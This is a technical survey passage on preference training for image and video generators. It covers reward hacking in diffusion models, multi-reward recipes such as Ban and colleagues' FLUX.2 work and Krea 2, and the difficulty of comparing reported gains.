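$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}\;e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

Suppose two portraits are equally good and equally common in the original model, but the reward model gives the one with waxy skin an extra 0.5 points. With $\beta = 0.5$, the trained generator makes the waxy portrait 2.7 times as often as the other, and with $\beta = 0.1$, 148 times as often. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty, which lets the reward rise further but also amplifies the reward model's error.

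In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked reward hacking in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, using a reward model they had built from the same generator. During training with Flow-GRPO, the reward rose from −0.94 to 5.06, and it kept rising after ratings from two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had peaked. Faults became visible in the images around step 1,020, even though the run included a KL penalty.

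A second run used the reward model HPSv3, trained on the same mixture of preference data, and broke down at about the same stage. Its images became too saturated and too high in contrast, while the first run's had muted colours and out-of-place faces. The preference data alone therefore doesn't determine which faults appear, and a developer has to look at the images to find out.

Rewards that a program computes have the same problem. When He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on spelling without a KL penalty, its spelling score rose from 0.58 to 0.93 in 600 steps. But the images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds, and the GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

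### Signs to look for

| Sign | Prompts that reveal it |
|---|---|
| Garbled lettering nobody asked for | scenes without text, such as a laid table |
| Photographic textures in place of a drawing | named illustration styles |
| Added ornament and extra objects | plain objects, logos, "no background" |
| Extra fingers and malformed limbs | people holding or passing things |
| Oversaturated or unnaturally dark images | ordinary scenes in daylight |
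| Stiff, frontal faces and objects | groups and action scenes |

At each checkpoint, the developer can generate images for such prompts from the same starting noise and compare them with the original model's. It also helps to sort the training images by reward and look at the top ones, where any exploit will be concentrated. The checks have to be frequent. In one run in *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), image quality began to collapse after only about 160 steps, while the score kept rising.

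A person should inspect some of the generated images. Lee and colleagues at Krea found that general-purpose vision-language models often miss malformed hands and limbs that are obvious to people, so they trained a separate reward model for such defects.

### A recipe with checks on the preference reward

Ban and colleagues designed their training recipe for FLUX.2-dev to address these failures. It combines a preference reward, either their Arena reward model or PickScore, with three kinds of checks.

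The first is a checklist for faithfulness to the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro turns each training prompt into an average of 18 yes-or-no questions. For a colouring-book mandala that includes tiny skulls, one question is whether the image contains skulls, and the next is whether they are tiny. If the first answer is no, the second also counts as no. The vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B answers the questions for each generated image, and the reward is the share of yes answers.

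A checklist of requested things doesn't penalize the generator for adding others. One prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A model trained on preference and faithfulness drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The second check, a constraint reward, therefore checks for things that shouldn't be there, such as unrequested objects or scenery behind a logo.

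This reward would do harm if it applied to every prompt. The prompt "Cat in red moccasins" leaves the setting open, so a garden behind the cat is not a mistake. Another Gemini model therefore labels each prompt strict, neutral or open, and the constraint reward applies only to strict prompts, about 31% of the total. When two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts, they agreed with the model on strict versus not strict 89.5% of the time. They disagreed with the model on 20 of the 120 prompts it labelled strict, so the reward still applies to some prompts that they did not consider strict.

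These rewards have different scales. If preference scores typically vary by 2 points within a batch and checklist scores by 0.1, adding them gives preference 20 times the influence. The recipe therefore normalizes each reward $a$ separately, using its mean and standard deviation in the current batch:

$$z^{(a)} = \frac{r^{(a)} - \mu^{(a)}}{\sigma^{(a)}}$$

It then adds the normalized rewards with equal weights.

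### Detectors that can only take away

Ban and colleagues developed the third check after examining 205 failures of the first trained model. They found two recurring faults: garbled or unrequested text, and photographic images where the prompt had named another style. They wrote a detector question for each. Garbled text can be recognised from one image, but to detect a drift towards photographs, Qwen compares the new image with the original model's image for the same prompt. It makes this comparison only when the prompt asks for a non-photographic style.

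The detectors act as a veto on the preference score $z$:

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if an active detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. An image with garbled text and a preference score of +1.2 gets $1.2 - 1.2 = 0$. If its score were −0.5, it would stay the same, because there is no positive part to remove. The score of a clean image doesn't change.

Ban and colleagues found that the veto worked better than a bonus for passing the detectors. With the veto, the win rate over the original model was 0.635, compared with 0.526 with the bonus. A generator can presumably get the bonus by producing clean but dull images.

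The veto can still fail because preference scores are normalized over the whole batch, while training compares images for the same prompt. Suppose the other images for a difficult prompt all have preference scores of −0.5 and the remaining rewards are equal. The vetoed image, at 0, then still has the highest score in its group, so training reinforces it. Capping a vetoed score at the group's average would largely fix this.

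### Averaging two trained adapters

Stage 1 of the recipe trains without detectors, and Stage 2 trains a separate model with them. The final model averages the two. Both stages train only LoRA adapters, which add a change $\Delta W$ to each frozen weight matrix, so the average is

$$\Delta W = \tfrac12\,\Delta W_1 + \tfrac12\,\Delta W_2$$

LoRA stores each change as a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$. Averaging the $A$s and the $B$s separately would give

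$$\tfrac14\,(B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2)$$

The two middle terms combine matrices from different runs. Ban and colleagues avoided these terms in the Arena version by joining the matrices end to end, which gives the exact average but doubles the adapter's size. They used the simpler method for the PickScore version, which also improved.

Averaging helped because the two models failed on different prompts. Of 1,000 test prompts, Stage 1 clearly lost to the original model on 204 and Stage 2 on 234, but both clearly lost on only 92. As a control, averaging two checkpoints from a single run gave win rates of 0.644 with the Arena reward and 0.561 with PickScore, while averaging models from the two different recipes gave 0.660 and 0.626. The difference is convincing only for PickScore, because the Arena error margins overlap.

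### Results on FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4

The table gives win rates over the original FLUX.2-dev, where 0.5 means no improvement. Each has a 95% margin of about 0.025.

| Training | Arena reward, judged by Gemini | Arena reward, judged by GPT-5.4 | PickScore, judged by Gemini | PickScore, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.577 | 0.537 |
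| Stage 1, adding constraints | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.581 | 0.611 |
| Stage 2, adding detectors | 0.635 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| Final, averaged | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.623 |

A preference reward alone brought no reliable gain, and a faithfulness reward alone did worse, scoring about 0.37 with either judge. Combining the two beat the original model in all four columns. The value of the constraint reward is less certain. With the Arena reward, it adds five points according to Gemini and almost nothing according to GPT-5.4, while with PickScore the gain is larger according to GPT-5.4.

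Rewards need to be chosen carefully, even when many are combined. Ban and colleagues also tried the multi-reward recipe released with DiffusionNFT, which combines PickScore, HPSv2 and a CLIP score, and adds GenEval and spelling rewards in some phases. The result won only 29% of comparisons with Gemini as judge and 40% with GPT-5.4.

The figures in the table are somewhat inflated, because Ban and colleagues chose the best of five checkpoints using the same prompts on which they report results. They then tested the chosen checkpoints on 791 prompts from another benchmark. The final model still won 60%, compared with 56.3% for Stage 1 and 55.6% for preference with faithfulness, so most of the constraint reward's advantage disappeared.

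In blind votes on Arena's live leaderboard, the final model scored 1,202 points and the original 1,133. That 69-point lead implies an expected win rate of about 60%. If the published margins of 13 and 14 points are independent 95% intervals, the true lead is probably between 50 and 88 points, so people do seem to prefer the final model to the original. Its lead over Stage 1 is only 12 points, which is too small to show that voters noticed the effect of the detectors and the averaging.

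The same approach helped less with Ideogram 4, a smaller model known for its lettering. Training was damaging its lettering, so Ban and colleagues added a spelling reward to every run. With the Arena reward but no faithfulness or constraint reward, the win rate was 0.266, far worse than with no training. Stage 1 reached 0.553. In live votes, the trained model scored 1,224 points, 20 more than the original, for an expected win rate of 53% against it.

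These results come from two generators and a single random seed, and nobody checked the faithfulness questions by hand. Ban and colleagues also didn't test the models in workflows where an AI agent plans several steps and uses tools. Qwen3.6-27B underlies the Arena reward model and also answers all the checklist and detector questions, so a fault it can't detect may pass every check. The detectors cover only two known faults, and Ban and colleagues didn't measure how much rarer these became.

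### Scoring single images or judging pairs

A developer can get a preference reward from a scalar Bradley-Terry model, which scores one image at a time, or from a vision-language model that compares two images and picks one. Scoring takes far less work because a group of 24 images needs 24 scores but 276 comparisons. Wang and colleagues measured the time per training step for four groups on the same hardware. With 8 images per group, scoring took 3 seconds and comparing pairs took 7. With 16 images, the times were 5 and 22 seconds.

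A pairwise judge can have position bias, and correcting it by judging each pair in both orders would double the number of comparisons in those timings. Scalar models don't have this bias because they score each image separately.

Accuracy is harder to compare. A pairwise judge can reason about the difference between two images, which should help when they are similar. Yang and colleagues list the accuracy of nine scalar models but include no pairwise judge. Their table also shows that accuracy depends on the test. PickScore predicts 70.5% of choices on its own test set and 65.6% on HPSv3's, while HPSv3 predicts 76.9% on its own and 65.1% on PickScore's. Lee and colleagues tried both formats for Krea 2 and chose the scalar model as the best balance of speed and quality, but they published no figures. A scalar model is the sensible default for training with large groups, and the slower pairwise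 judge can be kept for evaluation.

*Pref-GRPO* shows what pairwise judging can add. It compares all the images in a group and uses each image's win rate as its reward:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ beats } x_j]$$

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev and tested it on their own benchmark, UniGenBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether images meet specific requirements in 600 prompts. The original model scored 61.3. Training on HPSv2 scores lowered the score to 58.8 and produced oversaturated images. Training on scores from another reward model, UnifiedReward, raised it to 63.6 but made the images unnaturally dark. *Pref-GRPO* reached 69.5 without either fault.

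To separate the effects of the two changes, Wang and colleagues ran a control experiment that kept UnifiedReward's scores but converted them into win rates within each group. This greatly reduced the darkening but raised the benchmark score only to 64.3. So using win rates seems to have prevented most of the hacking, while most of the benchmark gain came from the better judge. A developer with only a scalar reward can make the same conversion with almost no extra computation.

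Wang and colleagues attribute the hacking to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies tiny score differences. Win rates don't fully solve this problem. If a judge consistently ranks eight nearly identical images, their win rates still run from 0 to 1, and the best image still gets an advantage of about 1.5. Win rates more likely help because an image that already beats the others gains nothing from a more extreme score.

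### Restraining only the suspicious images

A KL penalty on every image also holds back improvements that the reward model judges correctly. GARDO applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose reward looks least trustworthy. It ranks each image in the batch by the training reward and by two other scorers, LAION's aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, and calculates

$$U = w_{\text{training}} - \text{average}(w_{\text{others}})$$

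where each $w$ is the share of other images it beats. An image that beats 95% of the batch on spelling but only 20% and 30% on the other scorers gets $U = 0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$, so it is likely to receive the penalty.

Two further changes keep training from stalling or producing less varied images. The method replaces the reference model with the current model when the two diverge too far, or after a fixed number of steps. It also gives good images more weight if they differ from the rest of their group. Poor images get no extra weight for being different, so the generator isn't rewarded for images that are merely strange.

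He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. They did not use HPSv3 in training, so it is a useful independent check.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO matched the unrestrained run on GenEval and avoided most of the damage, though its HPSv3 score was still below the original model's. When He and colleagues trained on spelling and extended the run from 600 to 1,400 steps, the spelling score rose from 0.92 to 0.96 while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51. The method therefore delays hacking more than it prevents it, and developers still have to decide when to stop training. It also needs other scorers that don't share the training reward's mistakes.

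### Judging a trained model

Scorers left out of training are a necessary check, but they can miss reward hacking. Wang and colleagues trained a model on HPSv2 that produced oversaturated images, yet it scored higher than the original model on PickScore, ImageReward and LAION's aesthetic predictor. Like HPSv2, these scorers were trained on people's ratings of images and may share its bias towards vivid colour.

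Judges from different model families offer more protection, especially when they disagree. When Ideogram 4 was trained on the Arena, faithfulness and spelling rewards, its win rate was 0.401 with Gemini as the judge and 0.579 with GPT-5.4. Training therefore made the model worse according to Gemini but better according to GPT-5.4, and a disagreement like this needs to be checked with human votes.

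The votes should be blind, with separate questions about looks and faithfulness. If there are no ties, about 200 independent votes are usually enough to detect a true win rate of 60%, but detecting 55% takes about 800. Some voters should come from outside the group whose votes trained the reward model. For Ban and colleagues, Arena's visitors supplied both the training votes and the final test. The 69 points therefore show that the model suits those visitors, but may overstate its appeal to others.

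Test prompts should come from real users and include awkward requests. Ban and colleagues used real requests, but removed very short prompts, prompts in other languages and prompts that depended on obscure names from both training and validation. This made training more stable, but the validation results don't cover those requests. A developer who filters training prompts this way should leave the test prompts unfiltered and use a separate set of prompts to choose the checkpoint.

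The developer should test the original and trained models, with the same settings, on abilities that training didn't reward. Spelling, counting, spatial relations, unfashionable styles and variety among images from the same prompt need separate scores, because an average can hide a large loss. In the HPSv2 run, the overall UniGenBench score fell by 2.5 points, but the score for following a requested style fell by almost nine. Setting a maximum acceptable loss for each ability before training makes it harder to excuse such a drop when the preference score looks good.

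## Published recipes for image generators, 2023 to 2026

Developers have reported which of these stages they combined and in what order. In 2023 and 2024, a typical recipe had one step after pretraining, either fine-tuning on a dataset or a round of DPO. By late 2025, typical recipes had three or more such steps, often with a separate reward for each kind of fault.

The table covers 12 models. Playground v2.5 comes from the design service Playground, the Seedream models from ByteDance, HunyuanImage 3.0 from Tencent, and Qwen-Image and Z-Image from separate teams at Alibaba. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) introduced the Qwen team's first image generator. A later section covers *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) along with methods from language models. The row for FLUX.1 Krea is based on Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*. Results marked "whole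 model" reflect every change the developer made, such as a larger network or better captions.

| Model | Data selection | Supervised tuning | Preference pairs | Training on rewards | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu, September 2023 | automatic filters | 2,000 hand-picked images | none | none | 82.9% to 15.4% on looks against the untuned model |
| Playground v2.5, February 2024 | balanced image shapes | images that users rated highly | none | none | FID from 7.07 to 4.48 since version 2 (whole model) |
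| Stable Diffusion 3, March 2024 | drops duplicates and low aesthetic scores | none described | DPO | none | GenEval from 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Seedream 2.0, March 2025 | quality filters in stages | yes | used to train reward models | looks, match with prompt, lettering | mainly comparisons with rivals (whole model) |
| Seedream 3.0, April 2025 | keeps images with small defects | yes, with captions about style | used to train the reward model | a large vision-language reward model | mainly comparisons with rivals (whole model) |
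| FLUX.1 Krea, July 2025 | starts from a model by Black Forest Labs | hand-picked images and some from Krea 1 | TPO, on in-house judgments | none | no figure for the tuning alone |
| Qwen-Image, August 2025 | seven stages, no AI-generated images | clear, detailed, bright, photorealistic images | DPO on people's best and worst picks | small GRPO stage, reward model unnamed | GenEval from 0.87 to 0.91 |
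| Seedream 4.0, September 2025 | adds teaching material and formulas | yes, shared with image editing | used to train reward models | yes, shared with image editing | mainly comparisons with rivals (whole model) |
| HunyuanImage 3.0, September 2025 | keeps under 45% of 10 billion images | images annotated by people | DPO | MixGRPO, SRPO and ReDA | 14.1 points more wins than losses against version 2.1 (whole model) |
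| Z-Image, November 2025 | balanced by concept | rare concepts shown more often | DPO for lettering and counting | GRPO for realism, looks and instructions | rank in Alibaba's AI Arena (whole model) |
| Krea 2, May 2026 | light quality filters, no AI-generated images | small sets for separate domains, merged | synthetic pairs, then in-house judgments | four rewards, GRPO-style | top ten on Artificial Analysis (whole model) |
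| Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, June 2026 | as for Qwen-Image-2.0 | as for Qwen-Image-2.0 | see later section | reinforcement learning | see later section |

### From a tuning set to a preference stage

Li, Kamko and colleagues (2024), in *Playground v2.5*, followed Emu's approach but mostly used users' ratings in place of the judgments of Meta's photography specialists. Their system automatically selected highly rated images from several sources, so they could rebuild the set whenever the model's weaknesses changed. They wanted to improve the details that people notice first in pictures of other people, such as eyes, hair and the light on a face.

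The drop in FID doesn't isolate the effect of the tuning, because it also reflects a better balance of aspect ratios and a new noise schedule, which gave the images stronger colour and contrast. The reference images for this FID are 30,000 pictures made with Midjourney, so a lower score means that Playground's output had become more like that of a rival generator with a strong house style, which may or may not be what users wanted.

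A tuning set contains no information about which of a model's own images people reject. Stable Diffusion 3 added that information with DPO. Esser and colleagues trained only LoRA weights, for 4,000 updates on the 2-billion-parameter model and 2,000 on the 8-billion-parameter one, which is very little training compared with pretraining. They also compared the model with and without DPO, which the Playground report did not do. On 128 captions from PartiPrompts, raters preferred the DPO version for both quality and match with the prompt, although it did worse on object placement.

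### Separate rewards at ByteDance

For Seedream 2.0, ByteDance used preference pairs to train three reward models, for visual appeal, match with the prompt and lettering, and then trained the generator to raise their scores directly. The lettering reward applied only to prompts that asked for text. Ban and colleagues later used their constraint reward in a similar way. Both teams did this because a reward that makes sense for a poster can make a landscape worse.

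The Seedream team also updated the reward models as the generator changed. After a round of training, annotators judged the new generator's images on difficult prompts, and the team retrained the reward model on its bad cases. The generator then continued training against the improved reward model. This should delay reward hacking, because the reward model is regularly trained on the kind of image the generator has started to produce.

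Seedream 3.0 replaced the earlier CLIP-style reward models with a vision-language model. The developers phrase the criterion as a question about the image and use the probability that the model answers "yes". In its usual form, the reward is

$$r = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the reward is 0.75. The team enlarged the reward model from 1 billion to more than 20 billion parameters and found that larger versions judged preferences better. That is a good reason for the change, but the team gives no figure for how much it improved the generator. ByteDance extended the same stages to image editing in Seedream 4.0, so one model learns both to generate and to edit images.

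### Stages with separate jobs

Of the recipes in the table, Qwen-Image most clearly separates the roles of DPO and GRPO. The Qwen team runs DPO, which takes less compute, at a relatively large scale, then uses GRPO for a short final refinement.

For the DPO data, the team generates several images per prompt from different starting noise, and annotators pick the best and the worst. They can also mark the whole group as unsatisfactory. Without this option, annotators would have to choose among four bad images, which would teach the model to prefer the least bad one.

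When a prompt comes with a reference image, annotators compare the generated images with it. If the worst one differs greatly from the reference, the two become a preference pair, with the reference preferred. This gives the model an example better than anything it produced itself. However, a photograph differs from a generated image in many ways unrelated to the fault being corrected, and the model can reduce the DPO loss by learning any of those differences.

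*Qwen-Image Technical Report* compares the model on GenEval before and after this training:

| Skill | After supervised tuning | After DPO and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Counting | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Colours | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Overall | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Position scores improved most, as in Zhang and Liu's tests, and account for over a third of the total gain. The comparison doesn't show how much each method contributed, because the table has no scores for the model after DPO alone. It also doesn't measure whether the images look better, which was presumably a large part of why people were asked to pick the best ones.

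Other developers use different training methods for different skills. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* describes DPO on broad, general prompts, followed by GRPO on a small set of prompts that ask for text. The GRPO prompts cover posters, title cards, product labels and screen designs in Chinese and English, with text ranging from short slogans to several lines. The developers reason that lettering is a known weakness of diffusion models, so GRPO, which takes more compute, should be used only for that.

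Z-Image's developers divide the work in nearly the opposite way. They use DPO for lettering and counting, where a vision-language model can propose a right and a wrong image and people only have to confirm the pair. They then use GRPO to improve realism, aesthetics and instruction following together. Both arrangements are sensible, because a lettering error gives a clear pair for DPO as well as a clear reward for GRPO. The choice depends on what else the developer needs each stage for.

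HunyuanImage 3.0 has the longest sequence of alignment stages. Tencent uses DPO mainly to reduce distorted bodies and objects, then MixGRPO to make images look better and match the prompt more closely. It then applies SRPO, which uses the gradient of a differentiable reward to make images more realistic, and ReDA, which moves the generator's output towards a varied set of high-scoring images.

The published results for these models don't include a comparison between several stages and a single stage given the same compute, which would be needed to justify so many stages. They also don't include a test of the reverse order. The case for several stages rests on the methods' different resource needs and other requirements, and on several competing teams having settled on the same order of fine-tuning, then training on preference pairs, then training with rewards. Those teams read each other's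 reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had chosen the order independently.

### Krea 2, stage by stage

Krea launched Krea 2 in May 2026 and published its technical report in June. In *Introducing Krea 2*, Krea (2026) explains that it concentrated on style because most generators handle complex prompts well but tend to return polished, safe images. The technical report is a good full example because preference training normally pushes models towards the kind of images Krea wanted to avoid.

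**Mid-training.** After pretraining on a broad collection with few quality filters, Lee and colleagues continue training on a more selective one. They choose sources known for good images in particular visual domains, then group the images into clusters by content, and those clusters into larger ones. They sample across the clusters so that common subjects don't crowd out rare ones. A vision-language model labels each cluster based on its most typical images and flags suspicious clusters, and people decide which to drop.

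Sampling by cluster can still lose individual people and things, such as a footballer who shares a cluster with thousands of others. To prevent this, the team ranked English Wikipedia articles by how other articles link to them, kept the top 90%, and removed subjects that no picture could show, which left about 5 million concepts. They searched the captions for each concept, favoured images whose captions mentioned rare ones, and repeated the search on the finished sample to make sure that no concept had disappeared entirely. The sample has to cover these concepts because, in the team's experience, later stages rarely add the ability to depict them.

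**Supervised tuning.** The team tuned separate checkpoints on small hand-picked sets and merged them. They found that once a set is large enough, its quality matters far more than its size, but they don't say how large is enough.

The preference-pair stage starts with synthetic pairs and ends with in-house judgments. Its loss is STPO, Krea's variant of DPO. The synthetic pairs follow a strategy similar to delta learning, an idea from language models that a model can learn something useful from the difference between two examples even if neither is excellent. An image from a strong version of a generator and one from a weaker version make a usable pair without a human vote.

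This order saves human effort because people don't have to label faults that synthetic pairs can already correct. It also lets a small group make the final decisions about taste. This may help a company that wants a distinctive model, but a developer who wants broad appeal would need a wider group of judges.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, using a GRPO-style method with four separate rewards, for aesthetics, prompt match, text rendering and structural defects. The aesthetic reward model has the most influence. For prompt match and text rendering, Lee and colleagues instead use a checklist for each prompt, much as Ban and colleagues do, because a judge can check both against the user's request.

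The team added the fourth reward because training only for visual appeal and prompt match produced images that seemed fine at first glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text.

**Choosing prompts.** The team monitors how much the rewards vary among images for the same prompt, and spends less compute on prompts where they hardly differ. Suppose an image either passes or fails, with a pass rate of $p$. The chance that a group of $G$ images contains at least one of each is

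$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The chance that a group of 16 samples contains both passes and failures is almost 100% at a pass rate of 50%, 81% at 10%, and 28% at 2%. It is also 28% at a pass rate of 98%, so prompts the model almost always passes waste as much compute as those it almost always fails.

Lee and colleagues leave out classifier-free guidance both when they generate images for reinforcement learning and when they update the model, so the model trains on the same distribution it samples from and each image takes less compute. They chose this after comparing several settings, but don't report the results.

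The last stage, distillation, is optional. It trains a copy of the model to reach a similar image in fewer steps and to reproduce the effect of guidance in a single prediction. A generator that needs 40 steps with guidance makes 80 predictions per image, whereas a distilled version with eight steps would make eight. The team uses Trajectory Distribution Matching, which compares the two models' distributions at several noise levels along the path, while its better-known predecessor compares only finished images. The method works for different numbers of steps, which was the team's main requirement. It also needs no training images and has few settings to adjust.

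### The prompt expander needs preference training too

Krea 2 was trained mostly on long, detailed captions, but users type short prompts, so a separate language model, the prompt expander, rewrites each prompt before it reaches the generator. The expander affects the look of the image as much as any training stage, because it determines what a user who types "a cat" will get.

Lee and colleagues first had another language model rewrite long captions as short, conversational requests, and trained the expander to turn the requests back into the captions. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for the quality of the resulting images and checks that the expansion stayed faithful to the request. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GDPO, is a variant of GRPO that normalizes each reward separately before combining them.

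The training prompts came from real use, downvotes, bug reports and known failures. The team selected those that were "hard but not hopeless", for the same reason as in the generator's own training.

The expander soon learned to earn high rewards by rewriting every request in the same safe style. The team therefore added a reward for differences among the images from one prompt, measured with DINOv3, an image-recognition network. When they gradually reduced this reward during training, variety collapsed as soon as its weight became too small, so they kept it active to the end. This is one of the more useful observations in the report, although it comes without figures, because a developer could train a varied generator and then lose the variety in the model that writes its prompts.

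Users can turn the expansion off. According to fal (2026), which sells access to Krea 2, a "creativity" setting ranges from free interpretation to "raw", where the model draws only what the prompt describes.

### What the evidence for Krea 2 amounts to

Lee and colleagues give reasons for nearly every choice they made after pretraining but report almost no measurements. They report that Krea 2 ranks in the top ten on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard and second among models from independent laboratories. That ranking reflects the whole system, so it doesn't show whether the artifact reward, the second round of pairs or the choice of prompts was worth the effort.

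According to fal, Krea 2 Medium received extensive post-training and gives consistent results, especially for illustration and painting. Krea 2 Large received lighter post-training, and its images are rawer and more varied, with motion blur and grain. fal says its best images are better than any Medium can produce. This fits the view that preference training makes a model more reliable but narrows its range, though Large also has more than twice as many parameters, which may explain part of the difference. The description also comes from a sales partner.

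Outsiders can investigate some of this themselves. Krea has released the weights of Krea 2 Raw, a checkpoint from before the later post-training.

Two newer releases add little to the comparison so far. Black Forest Labs (2026) announced FLUX 3 in July, focusing on joint training on images, video and sound. In October, gen-ai.news reported the launch of Krea 3 (*Krea launched Krea 3 for fast and precise image editing*, 2026). Krea's technical report on the model covers reinforcement learning. However, Krea 3 edits existing images, and a good edit has to leave most of the picture unchanged, so its rewards measure different qualities from those for Krea 2.

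### What the makers of closed products disclose

Companies that sell access to a generator without releasing it usually say much less about its training.

| Product | What the maker has disclosed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | training on 95% machine-written captions | whether it had a preference stage |
| Image generation in GPT-4o | "aggressive post-training", with human feedback | methods, rewards and amount of data |
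| GPT Image 2, ChatGPT Images 2.5 | no preference recipe known | whether and how OpenAI used preferences |
| Imagen 3 | filters for unsafe, poor and AI-generated images; machine-written captions | whether it had a preference stage |
| Nano Banana line | no preference recipe known | whether and how Google used preferences |
| Midjourney | users' ratings help "fine-tune and calibrate" new models | the training method and any use of upscales |

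OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 3, *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023), describes the captions in detail but explicitly leaves out the model's training and implementation. The company was slightly more open about the image generator it built into GPT-4o in March 2025. Its announcement used the phrase in the table, and the project's lead researcher told the Wall Street Journal that human trainers had marked typos and malformed hands and faces in generated images. So OpenAI has used human feedback for at least one image model. It probably still does for its newer products, but this is an inference.

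Google's report on Imagen 3 describes extensive comparisons of the finished model by human raters. Companies can collect such votes without training on them, so neither these comparisons nor a high Arena score shows that a model was trained on human preferences.

Open reports can also have large gaps. In Fast Company's *Welcome to the age of the underdog AI model*, Krea's co-founder Victor Perez describes seven months of building and hand-labelling a dataset, but the company doesn't disclose where the images came from. The Qwen team publishes its GRPO formula but doesn't name the reward model, which probably affects the result more than the formula does.

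### Why the reported gains can't be compared

The first table shows that DPO raised Stable Diffusion 3's GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.71, and preference training raised Qwen-Image's from 0.87 to 0.91. The gains are similar in size, but Qwen-Image's removed 31% of its remaining failures, compared with 9% for Stable Diffusion 3, because it started with fewer. Neither figure measures how good the images look.

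Even a model's starting score depends on how it is tested. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has GenEval scores of 0.63, 0.51 and 0.24 in earlier sections because researchers differed in whether they used guidance and whether they counted extra objects as errors. The 0.39 gap between the highest and lowest scores is almost ten times the gain reported for Qwen-Image.

Flow-GRPO used GenEval as a training target as well as a test, so its score shows how well a model can learn a skill that the test defines. Stable Diffusion 3 did not use GenEval as a training target. The Qwen-Image team has not published its reward, so outsiders cannot tell whether Qwen-Image did.

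Win rates are hard to compare across developers, who treat ties differently and test against different opponents. In Emu's test of prompt match on PartiPrompts, the tuned model won 36.7% of votes and lost 21.0%. Its win rate is 37% if ties count as losses, 58% if they count as half a win, and 64% if they are left out. Tencent reports wins minus losses, and its 14.1 points for HunyuanImage 3.0 correspond to a 57% win rate with ties counted as half a win. Meta compared Emu with the same model before tuning, while Tencent compared its model with an older product of a different design.

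Win rates also depend on the judge, as Gemini and GPT-5.4 showed when they disagreed about the models that Ban and colleagues had trained.

Alibaba ranks its own models on AI Arena, a public voting platform it built, though the votes are blind and each model in the Qwen team's comparison had at least 10,000. More than 200 evaluators took part, using about 5,000 prompts. Qwen-Image came third, 30 points behind Google's Imagen 4 Ultra, which implies that it would win about 46% of votes between the two. The team left out prompts for Chinese text because most closed rivals can't write it reliably. That was fair to the rivals, but Chinese text is one of Qwen-Image's greatest strengths, so the ranking may understate its value to someone who designs posters in Chinese.

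Published scores don't always show which version of a model was tested. In the GenEval results, "Qwen-Image" is the version before reinforcement learning and "Qwen-Image-RL" is the version after. The results for two other benchmarks, DPG and OneIG-Bench, list only "Qwen-Image", so a reader can't be sure whether the tested model had any preference training.

The developer could measure the effect of each stage by saving a checkpoint before and after it, generating images from both with the same prompts, starting noise and guidance, and showing them to the same voters. The developer already has everything this requires. With an open checkpoint such as Krea 2 Raw, people outside the company can at least measure the combined effect of all the later stages.

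## Preference training for video generators

Developers of video generators use the same stages as image teams, from fine-tuning on selected clips to training with rewards. But a clip can fail in ways a still image can't. A runner's legs may swap places halfway through, a coat may change colour, or nothing may move at all. Newer models also generate sound, so speech can fall out of sync with lip movements.

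### Slow to watch and slow to generate

Raters have to watch both clips before choosing between them. For the dataset used to train the reward model VideoReward, three raters judged each of 182,000 pairs, and most of the clips lasted five or six seconds. Watching every pair once would have taken the raters about 1,500 hours in total.

Generating clips also takes a lot of compute. Tencent's *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) lists a generation time of 28 seconds on eight H800 GPUs for a five-second clip at 720p, even with several acceleration methods. At that rate, a group of eight clips for one prompt takes about 30 GPU-minutes. Doubling the clip length more than triples the generation time, unless the model skips part of its attention computation.

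Training on shorter clips is faster. *ContentV* (2025) cut clips from 125 frames to 29 for its reward training and left out the KL penalty to save computation. At 24 frames per second, 29 frames last about 1.2 seconds, so the reward can't detect later errors, such as a coat that changes colour in the third second.

DPO is the less compute-intensive option for video, as it is for images. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey, states that DPO also suits video because good reward models are hard to train.

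### VideoReward: three questions about each pair

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, built VideoReward with the team behind Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou. The two first authors also led the work on Flow-GRPO. They used 12 generators to make 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts, and combined them into the 182,000 pairs. For each pair, annotators chose a winner or declared a tie on three separate questions:

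- **Visual quality:** are the frames plausible, sharp, detailed and attractive?
- **Motion quality:** is the movement stable, natural, smooth and clear, and is there enough of it?
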